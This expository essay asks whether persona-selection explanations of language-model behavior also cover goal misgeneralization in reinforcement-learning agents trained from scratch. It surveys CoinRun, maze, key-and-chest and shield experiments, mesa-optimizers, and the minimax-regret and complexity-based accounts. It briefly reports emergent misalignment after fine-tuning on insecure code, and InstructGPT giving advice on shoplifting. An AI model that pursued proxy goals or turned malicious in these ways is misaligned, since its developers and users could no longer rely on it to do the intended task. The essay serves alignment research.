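# Persona explanations and reinforcement learning agents trained without language

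## What a persona explanation claims, and which agents it leaves out

A persona explanation attributes an AI system's behavior to the character it is playing. Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from human writing how many people and fictional characters talk and act. According to this kind of explanation, further training selects and refines one of these characters, and the system's behavior, good or bad, follows from that character's traits. Researchers have mostly used the idea to explain bad behavior that nobody trained for.

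Learning systems other than language models also pick up goals nobody intended. A network trained by trial and error to find its way through mazes or play a video game can end up pursuing the wrong goal very skillfully. Since such a network is trained without any text, something other than a persona must produce its unintended goal, and the same cause may produce unintended goals in language models too. Persona explanations might therefore describe learned motivation in general, one special case of it, or only language models.

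### Training from scratch and training on text

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and a program scores the results with a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network's policy is how it chooses an action in each situation. An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the reward in its task.

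AlphaZero, a board-game program from the company DeepMind, is a well-known case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and let it play against itself. For each position the network produces a probability for every move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search procedure uses both to simulate continuations and returns better move probabilities, *π*. When the game ends with result *z* (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce

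*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts, the middle term penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. None of the terms refers to a human player. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

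A language model, by contrast, starts with pretraining, in which the network is given the start of a document and learns to predict what comes next, across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained network. Post-training is the stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant, and it often includes reinforcement learning. Reward therefore shapes both kinds of system, but a language model has already learned from all that text before reinforcement learning begins.

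### When skill survives and the goal does not

Some trained agents perform badly in situations unlike those they met in training, which are called out-of-distribution. Others keep their skills but use them for a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that ran to the end of a game level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect.

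Their definition distinguishes a wrong goal from no goal by comparing two probabilities for the path *τ* that an agent follows in the new environment. The first, *p*_agt(*τ*), is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would follow that path, averaged over the possible reward functions. The second, *p*_dev(*τ*), is the probability that a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing, would follow it, averaged over the possible devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and *p*_agt(*τ*) is on average greater than *p*_dev(*τ*).

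That target is a proxy goal, which correlates with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and such a proxy must exist. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but meeting them does not determine whether the network learns the proxy or the intended goal. The definition is also purely behavioral. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes policies that act "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", which implies nothing about what is inside the network.

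More capability does not fix the problem and can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. If the model of reward is biased, a better model of the world only helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### From inner optimizers to characters

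For some years the leading account of such failures was about optimization rather than characters. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) began from the fact that training is a search for weights that score well on a chosen objective. The resulting network might also search, over plans or actions, by a standard of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, its standard the mesa-objective, and the job of making that standard match the training objective inner alignment. Their toy example was a maze agent rewarded for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. An agent that learned to reach red things would earn the same reward as one that learned to reach doors, and only a maze with blue doors would show which it had learned. This was a thought experiment, and they conceded that the conditions under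 which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. The account did not depend on language, but the related idea of goal misgeneralization was soon applied to language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* relays a conjecture that goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, competently answered questions about committing crimes. Persona explanations start instead from something specific to networks trained on human text. The older account applied to both maze agents and chatbots, if it applied at all, but it is not obvious that persona explanations apply to maze agents.

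### The persona selection model

For the newer account, researchers now tend to cite *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate diverse personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems. They also claim that post-training then refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this Assistant. They do not claim to have originated the idea, only to have named it and collected the evidence.

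The argument for the claim about pretraining is that a network must model personas to predict text well. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network needs some model of David's ambition and of what Linda does not know. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly, as the characteristics, above all the values, that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends. Persona and situation together predict the behavior, so inferring the persona makes the text easier to predict. The paper treats the claim that pretraining teaches models to do this as a hypothesis.

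Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, says most plainly that post-training's refinements stay roughly within the space of existing personas. Later work has adopted this framing. For example, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which tries to make unwanted personas hard to call up, describes post-training as selecting and refining an Assistant from a broader set.

The two claims imply a rule for predicting generalization, meaning what a model will do in cases its training did not cover. Given a training example with input *x* and output *y*, one asks, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds may also claim that the United States has 38 states, because a person who uses those names probably lives in the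 nineteenth century. The input matters as much as the output, so the rule predicts different results from nearly identical training data. A programmer who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, while one who adds it unasked may be malicious.

In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as teaching a probability distribution over personas, and each training example as evidence that shifts it. For a hypothesis *h* about what the Assistant is like, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

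P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) · P(*h*).

A commenter on the post objected that the rule could fit almost any result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so harmless behavior from models fine-tuned on such code would also have counted as a success for the rule. A co-author replied that the rule should predict the change from the original model, so how common malice was at the start cancels out. For example, if the odds of a malicious Assistant against a careless one start at 1 to 100, and a malicious programmer is five times as likely as a careless one to produce the training example, the odds rise to 5 to 100, which is still low.

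The reply is sound for a single example, but applied literally to many, it predicts too much malice. Ten such examples, counted as independent evidence, would bring the odds to nearly 100,000 to 1 in favor of malice, yet the same author notes that broadly malicious behavior remains quite rare in models fine-tuned this way. Fine-tuning may therefore resemble Bayesian updating without being an instance of it. Marks and colleagues, for different reasons, also think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only Bayesian updating.

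The persona model also allows a network to learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for calling software tools. It does not require the Assistant to be one coherent character in every context, the network to always stay in character, or the simulation to be good. It leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does.

### Three working parts

A persona explanation requires a repertoire of personas, a process that selects among them, and traits that tend to occur together. A learning system could have one of these without the others.

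A persona explanation requires a repertoire of characters that already exists and works before the training it is meant to explain. In principle, a researcher can look for these characters in the network before fine-tuning begins, so the explanation is more than a redescription of behavior. AlphaZero had no such repertoire before its first game, because its weights were random and it made random moves.

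Selection is harder to define, since in a loose sense every learning algorithm selects one policy from all those a network could have. The persona account makes a stronger claim, that the candidates are characters the network can already simulate and that training shifts weight among them. Its supporters differ on how this happens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes post-training as assembling the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than inheriting it from any single one. The resulting patchwork could have values that no developer intended, and although its parts would come from human text, their combination might not.

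The persona account also needs traits that occur together in the model because they occur together in people. Without them, a repertoire of personas and a selection process would not explain why training on bird names changes what a model says about the number of states. Bird names and political geography are connected only through the sort of person who wrote about both, and a network can learn that connection only from a record of what such people wrote. The account uses the same kind of correlation to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

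### Agency without a character

Marks and colleagues ask how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains, and they discuss agents trained from scratch only in passing. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred states about, though they acknowledge that no established definition exists. At one extreme of the views they survey, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and may have alien purposes. Shoggoth-like agency is goal-directedness that belongs to the network itself and not to any character it simulates.

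Marks and colleagues then discuss AlphaZero, whose networks started with random weights and reached superhuman play without human demonstrations. Because the networks had no pretraining to draw on, they describe the networks' agency as "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". They argue that language models are different because these models have personas to reuse.

The remark is an inference from the absence of pretraining, not an experimental result. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero's playing strength (it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program) and did not look for goals or characters inside the network. The negative half of the inference, that AlphaZero has no persona, is hard to dispute if a persona is something a network learns by predicting what many people or characters do, since AlphaZero trained only by playing itself.

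The positive half of the claim, that these networks have an agency of their own, is less secure. AlphaZero looks ahead using a search procedure that its engineers wrote, and the rules of the game define winning. The network supplies the forecasts and the move probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished designed optimizers from learned ones when discussing TreeQN, another planning agent, and AlphaZero's search is designed. The agents that Langosco and colleagues studied are better examples. They are plain networks that map screen pixels to actions, so any aim their behavior shows must have come from training.

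Marks and colleagues count it as evidence for their model when an assistant behaves like the people and characters in its training text. They do not mention that AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, still found and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human openings. It and human players reached some of the same solutions to the same game. Humanlike behavior is therefore weak evidence of a persona when the task itself would reward that behavior. It is much stronger evidence when the task gives no reason for the behavior, as when a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

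Calling an agent "shoggoth-like" means only that it has no characters learned from text. It doesn't explain where the agent gets its goal, or why it gets that goal rather than another that would have earned the same reward.

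## How maze and game agents learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on four games in which pursuing a simpler goal earned as much reward as pursuing the intended one, or nearly as much. They then changed the levels so that the two goals required different behavior. The games come from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels. The agents saw only the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones. They trained for 200 million time steps on about 100,000 levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorizing sequences of moves.

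### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun the agent steers a small figure from the left end of a level, past obstacles and enemies, to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training the coin always lies at the far right, next to a wall. Its position at the far right comes from the game's original design, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach.

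In the changed levels the agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Sometimes it hit the coin on the way, so the number of coins collected is weak evidence of its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 changed levels, where it got the coin 59.13 percent of the time. A policy that picks at random among three rightward moves got it 55.50 percent of the time. The trained agent avoids hazards better than the random policy, which alone could explain the small gap. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own company's remedy and had a reason to make the ordinary agent look bad, but they also show the agent, with the coin visible behind it, jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall.

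Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agents, from ten training runs, earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they were evidently not steering toward it. These agents also had a memory and learned by a different algorithm, so the result does not depend on one design. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced that agent slightly.

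When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and a larger share increased this further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. The networks were therefore able to learn to go for the coin, but the original levels didn't require it.

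### Moving right or moving to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of the level might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end. Both goals produce the same behavior in every training level. To find out which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right.

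Another output of the same network, the critic, had learned something different. The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which one output, the actor, chooses the moves and the critic forecasts how much reward is still to come. Training compares the forecast with what actually happened and makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. When the agent plays, however, the actor does not use the critic's forecast.

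To see what affected the critic's forecasts, Langosco and colleagues compared them for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the forecast peaked just before the figure reached the wall, but the actor kept moving the figure past it.

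The critic's mistake is understandable because the wall always stood beside the coin in training, so it was a reliable sign that reward was near. But the actor learned with the help of the critic's forecasts and still ended up with a different proxy. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one. The result also makes it harder to attribute a single goal, or a single character, to the whole network.

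### Two mazes

In the first maze task, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. Procgen's version puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. It couldn't get there just by moving in one direction, because every maze is different and the route can involve detours.

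Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer perfectly predicted the reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, changing just 2 percent of the levels had a large effect. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent that goes to the corner still ends up near the cheese, while an agent that runs right can miss a randomly placed coin altogether.

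In the second maze task, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the color or the shape it had learned, but not both. It went for the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (*n* = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Training had rewarded color and shape together, so it did not establish which one defined the goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. The training data do not explain why the agent followed color, so the explanation must lie in how readily this kind of network picks up each feature.

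### Keys and chests

In the last of the four games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although the extra keys earned nothing and the detour delayed the reward. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because, in training, the agent picked up keys more often than it earned rewards, and picking up a key was still a good predictor of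 reward.

This game differs from CoinRun because keys and reward never matched perfectly. An agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would have earned nothing in training. The agent learned a mixture of collecting keys and opening chests that did well enough when keys were scarce.

### Shields, trees and a false guide

In one test by Shah and colleagues, letting an agent play for longer was enough to bring out a wrong goal, even though the rules and starting conditions stayed the same. The game has a 14-by-14 board with five apples, five monsters and five shields. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for running into a monster, unless it has a shield, when the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

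Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. After that, the agents have often destroyed every monster, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered boards without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

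The short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since the agents sometimes got a reward for an apple and never for a shield. The agents kept the wrong goal because pursuing it worked well in the situations that training covered.

In a second game the agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more slowly as the wood thins out. With *n* trees standing out of a maximum of ten, the chance that a new one appears is

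*r* = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + *n*) / log 11).

The chance of regrowth is about 29 percent with nine trees standing, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent keeps learning as it acts, and nobody resets the board. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" fitted its experience as well as "chop sustainably". It then became good enough to clear nearly every board, and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance to zero, the trees never came back. This example is weaker than the others because their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent could have done the intended task in the new situation with at most a little tuning. An agent that needs a long time to learn restraint may have lacked the skill as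 well as the goal.

In Shah and colleagues' third example, the agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit colored spheres in the right order. It does not know the order at the start, but a scripted partner visits the spheres correctly and sometimes disappears partway through, so the agent must remember the rest. The reward depends only on the agent's own visits. For the test, they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and scored far worse than random movement, even though it could observe each penalty. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of skill that hurt its score much less.

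Nobody designed this agent to go wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their other examples to go wrong, so those examples are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

Of these agents, the follower also comes closest to copying someone else's behavior. Besides learning from reward, it had a side task of predicting where its partner was. But its training included no human data, and its only training partner knew the right order. It learned to follow without encountering a variety of partners from which it could have learned different characters.

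### How one reward can fit two goals

In each of these cases, two goals call for the same moves in the situations the network meets during training, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Training still produces one set of weights, which determines what the network does in new situations. Testing the network on a level where the two goals call for different moves shows which goal its behavior fits. Shah and colleagues attribute which solution the network learns to its inductive biases and to chance, such as its random starting weights.

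They also give a small example that has no neural network and can be checked by hand. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and fits weights to the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. It then picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Alice first chooses a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. She then chooses a nonstop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7.

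Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. For her first choice, they give −10 to the flight she took and −12 and −13 to the others. The weights (1, −5, 2) describe someone who likes expensive night flights, and they give the same three flights 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights pick the flight she took, in her second choice as well as her first. Every flight she turned down had a stop, so a dislike of stops is enough to explain her choices, which barely constrain the other two weights. Offered a cheap nonstop flight by day and an expensive one by night, assistants using the two sets of weights would book different flights.

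A better reward function would not have helped in CoinRun, because the agent already got the reward if and only if it collected the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game as its example of a correctly specified goal. Agents can also learn a wrong goal that doesn't earn exactly the same reward as the intended one. With the keys, the shields and the cheese near the corner, the goal that agents learned was an imperfect proxy in training.

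This mechanism doesn't depend on how a network started out. Shah and colleagues apply the same label to language models, including in an example that involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you don't know" and the rule "ask something before you answer".

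Their other language model example is InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, but they are much less sure that it shows goal misgeneralization. The people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so training may have rewarded this kind of harmful answer, in which case no goal misgeneralized.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism does not predict which goal will result from training, only that either could.

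### Trying a persona explanation on CoinRun

Persona explanations are meant to fill this kind of gap. Applying one to CoinRun means asking what sort of character would respond to a picture of a level by moving right. Answers such as "an impatient one" or "one who likes to finish things" draw on what a human reader knows about people, while the network had received only pictures of the game and rewards.

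In the case of the archaic bird names, explaining the behavior by a character led to a prediction about the number of states. "A character who runs right" only restates the behavior it was meant to explain. It leads to no prediction about other behavior, because the network has no record of what else such characters do.

The Bayesian form of the rule makes it possible to say exactly where the explanation stops. Let *h*₁ be "goes for the coin" and *h*₂ be "goes right". In the training levels both lead to the same moves, so P(*y* | *x*, *h*) is the same for both and cancels out:

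P(*h*₁ | training) / P(*h*₂ | training) = P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂).

Training doesn't change the odds between two goals that it rewards equally. In a language model, the initial odds come from pretraining. Something also favors one goal in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues got the same behavior from several random starting points. But that preference must come from the network's design and the way it learns, since an agent trained from scratch has no earlier data to supply a distribution over characters.

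If *h* stands for goals or policies, the equation describes learning from evidence in general and no longer involves personas. It still gives a sensible account of the levels with moved coins, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ lead to different moves and the reward counts against *h*₂.

An agent may well pick up various tendencies early in training, such as jumping, heading right or approaching bright objects, and later training may select among them, as a defender of personas might argue. That would be a kind of selection, but the tendencies would still come from the training that the explanation is about, and none of them would be a model of anybody. Marks and colleagues would presumably not object, since they don't think AlphaZero's networks have persona-like agency either. The trial counts against a stronger thesis than theirs, that all learned motivation works by selecting a character.

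### Whether the agents have goals at all

If describing an agent as "a character who runs right" only restates its behavior, then perhaps describing it as "an agent whose goal is to go right" does too. The researchers themselves claim little more than a description of behavior. Shah and colleagues count a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing the corresponding task well. They don't require the model to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it, and several goals can fit the same behavior under their definition. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that other objectives might explain what they saw. Armstrong and colleagues describe their agent as "too afraid" of some monsters, but add a footnote asking readers to pardon the anthropomorphism.

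A claim about an agent's goal is more than a summary of its past behavior, because it makes predictions that can turn out to be false. "It goes to the wall" and "it goes right" described the CoinRun agent equally well until it was tested with a wall it could pass through. There the two descriptions made opposite predictions, and one of them was wrong all 114 times. Calling the agent "a character who runs right" adds no predictions to those of "it goes right".

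Talk of goals also marks a difference between kinds of failure. In a slide presentation, Langosco and colleagues set the agent that runs past the coin beside a case in which they altered the contrast of the image and the agent's skills failed. Their formal definition, which compares how well "agents" and "devices" account for a path, is an attempt to measure this difference. It also yields an estimate of which goal the agent has. For a path *τ* and a reward function *R*, with *η*(*R*) as the probability assigned to *R* beforehand,

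*η*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*).

They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. A larger value of −log *p* means a worse fit, and the last column gives the resulting probability that the path came from an agent.

| Path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
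| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts the paths as intended, and it counts the path with the wrong goal as no less goal-directed than those with the right goal. But Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths by hand to resemble the behavior of trained agents, and they did not compute the measure for the CoinRun agent. They say that the measure quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define.

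The result also depends on what counts as a device. In the grid test, a device could respond only to the kind of square it was facing, so it explains a long, direct path poorly. A device that could respond to the whole screen might explain the CoinRun agent much better, because "press right, and jump when something is in the way" describes almost everything that agent does. The objection is therefore strongest against the CoinRun agent and weaker against the mouse, because no short list of moves would have led the mouse to the same corner through mazes it had never seen.

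Another reply is to define "goal" more strictly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the term "internally represented goals", which covers learned models of reward and any representation that plays a similar role in a network that does not plan. Under this definition, whether an agent has a goal depends on its network as well as its behavior, so watching it play is not enough to tell. The answer may also differ between parts of the same network, since the CoinRun agent's critic favored the wall while its actor ran straight through it.

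## What decides which goal is learned when there are no characters to choose from

When two goals earn the same or nearly the same reward, three factors, none involving a character, help decide which one an agent trained from scratch learns: how often training includes levels where the goals require different moves, how easily the network learns the features that define each goal, and the order of training.

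### How often training separates two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains mathematically why a small share of changed levels, like the 2 percent in CoinRun, can affect which goal an agent learns, and why it is sometimes too small to do so. A level distinguishes two goals if some policy does as well as possible on the proxy goal but falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, *C*. For example, a maze with cheese in the corner does not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but a maze with cheese elsewhere usually does.

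Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the training levels. Suppose that a share *α* of these levels distinguish the goals and that the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most

(1 − *α*) · 0 + *α* · 1 = *α*.

In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best possible average. If it can stop anywhere within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. If a share *β* of deployment levels distinguish the goals, that policy can fall short of the best average there by more than *βC*. For example, if 1 percent of training levels and all deployment levels distinguish the goals, an agent could come within 0.01 of a perfect average in training and then fail on every level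 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and the researchers say they did not model inductive bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general proof that the same is possible in ambiguous training environments.

### Minimizing the worst case

The remedy that the minimax regret paper proposes is to stop averaging. Let *V*(*π*; *θ*) be the reward that policy *π* can expect in level *θ*. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

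*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*).

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret on any level, so a single level in which the proxy policy does badly counts against it, however rare that level is.

The policy can observe the whole level, so it could in principle act optimally in every level, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within *ε* of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, and so in any mixture of levels it meets in deployment. The proof doesn't depend on how common the distinguishing levels were, but it does assume that training can reach them and that the reward is correct when it does.

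When the researchers trained agents to prepare for the levels with the lowest reward instead of to minimize regret, the program choosing the levels tended to choose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80 percent of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with the usual 18 percent or so, and the agents never became competent. Minimizing regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve.

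The researchers tested both approaches in three small grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. Agents given standard training pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10 percent in the corner maze and the keys game, and about 1 percent in the dish maze, so the threshold evidently varies by task.

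The regret-based methods add an adversary, a program that finds levels with high estimated regret and gives the agent more practice in them. In the corner maze, every version of this method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and was given the best achievable score, worked at every nonzero share tested. Normally, however, the best score has to be estimated. With estimated scores, the editing method did worse than standard training in the keys game, because the agent rarely reached a good score by chance in the levels that distinguished the goals. If training contained no such levels, the adversary could succeed only when its edits could create them.

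Longer training also helped, but only a little. In the dish maze, when one level in a thousand distinguished the two goals, standard training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of standard training worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

### Simple policies come first

Longer training can change the goal because the agent may learn the proxy first and the intended goal later. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through training in a grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability, wherever it was. Later it headed reliably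 for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

Their explanation starts from an idealized learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. They measure complexity by a number *λ*, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. After *n* episodes, leaving out constants and smaller terms, the cost of a policy with average regret *G* is about

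*n* · *G* + *λ* · log *n*.

The learner favors the policy with the lower cost. A simple policy (*G*₁, *λ*₁) therefore gives way to a better but more complex one (*G*₂, *λ*₂) when

*n* · (*G*₁ − *G*₂) > (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁) · log *n*.

The left side grows faster than the right, so the better policy eventually replaces the simpler one. If levels that distinguish the two policies are rare, their average regret differs little and the switch comes late. If no levels distinguish them, *G*₁ equals *G*₂ and the simpler policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

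This would account for both the early proxies and the modest benefit of longer training in the dish maze. As Elliott and colleagues predicted, regret dropped sharply at each phase change while their estimate of complexity rose. But ordinary training differs from their idealized learner, and they tested only one simple environment. The theory also leaves open what makes a policy simple for a given network, which depends partly on how it receives its input.

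### How the input makes a feature salient

The dish maze shows this. The agent receives its surroundings as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. The minimax regret researchers used one grid for the cheese and six for the dish, all six with the same information. With only one grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly robust when few levels distinguished the two goals. Adding dish grids made standard training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. The researchers changed only how prominent the dish was in the input, and kept the maze and the reward the same.

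Prominence of this kind also explains an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, which looked like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agents often could not see both objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

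They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. This cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Many of these differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sequence of training levels.

The network receives a picture as three grids of brightness values, for red, green and blue. Yellow light on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. Most of the 100 agents trained on the yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

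Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the line in the green grid chose the green line, while those that had learned to use the red grid chose the gem. They suspected that the red and green lines gave different results because the background textures differed in brightness between the two colors. On plain black backgrounds the results were much more alike, and the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's preference between those two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

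That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it had probably learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. These agents split about evenly when offered a yellow line or a red gem, and the researchers do not know why.

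The results show that describing an agent's goal in the terms a person would use can be misleading. The original agent may have been responding to brightness in the red grid, though a person would naturally say it "likes yellow". Whether an agent used the red or the green grid was arbitrary, since either would have earned the reward. Chance can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.
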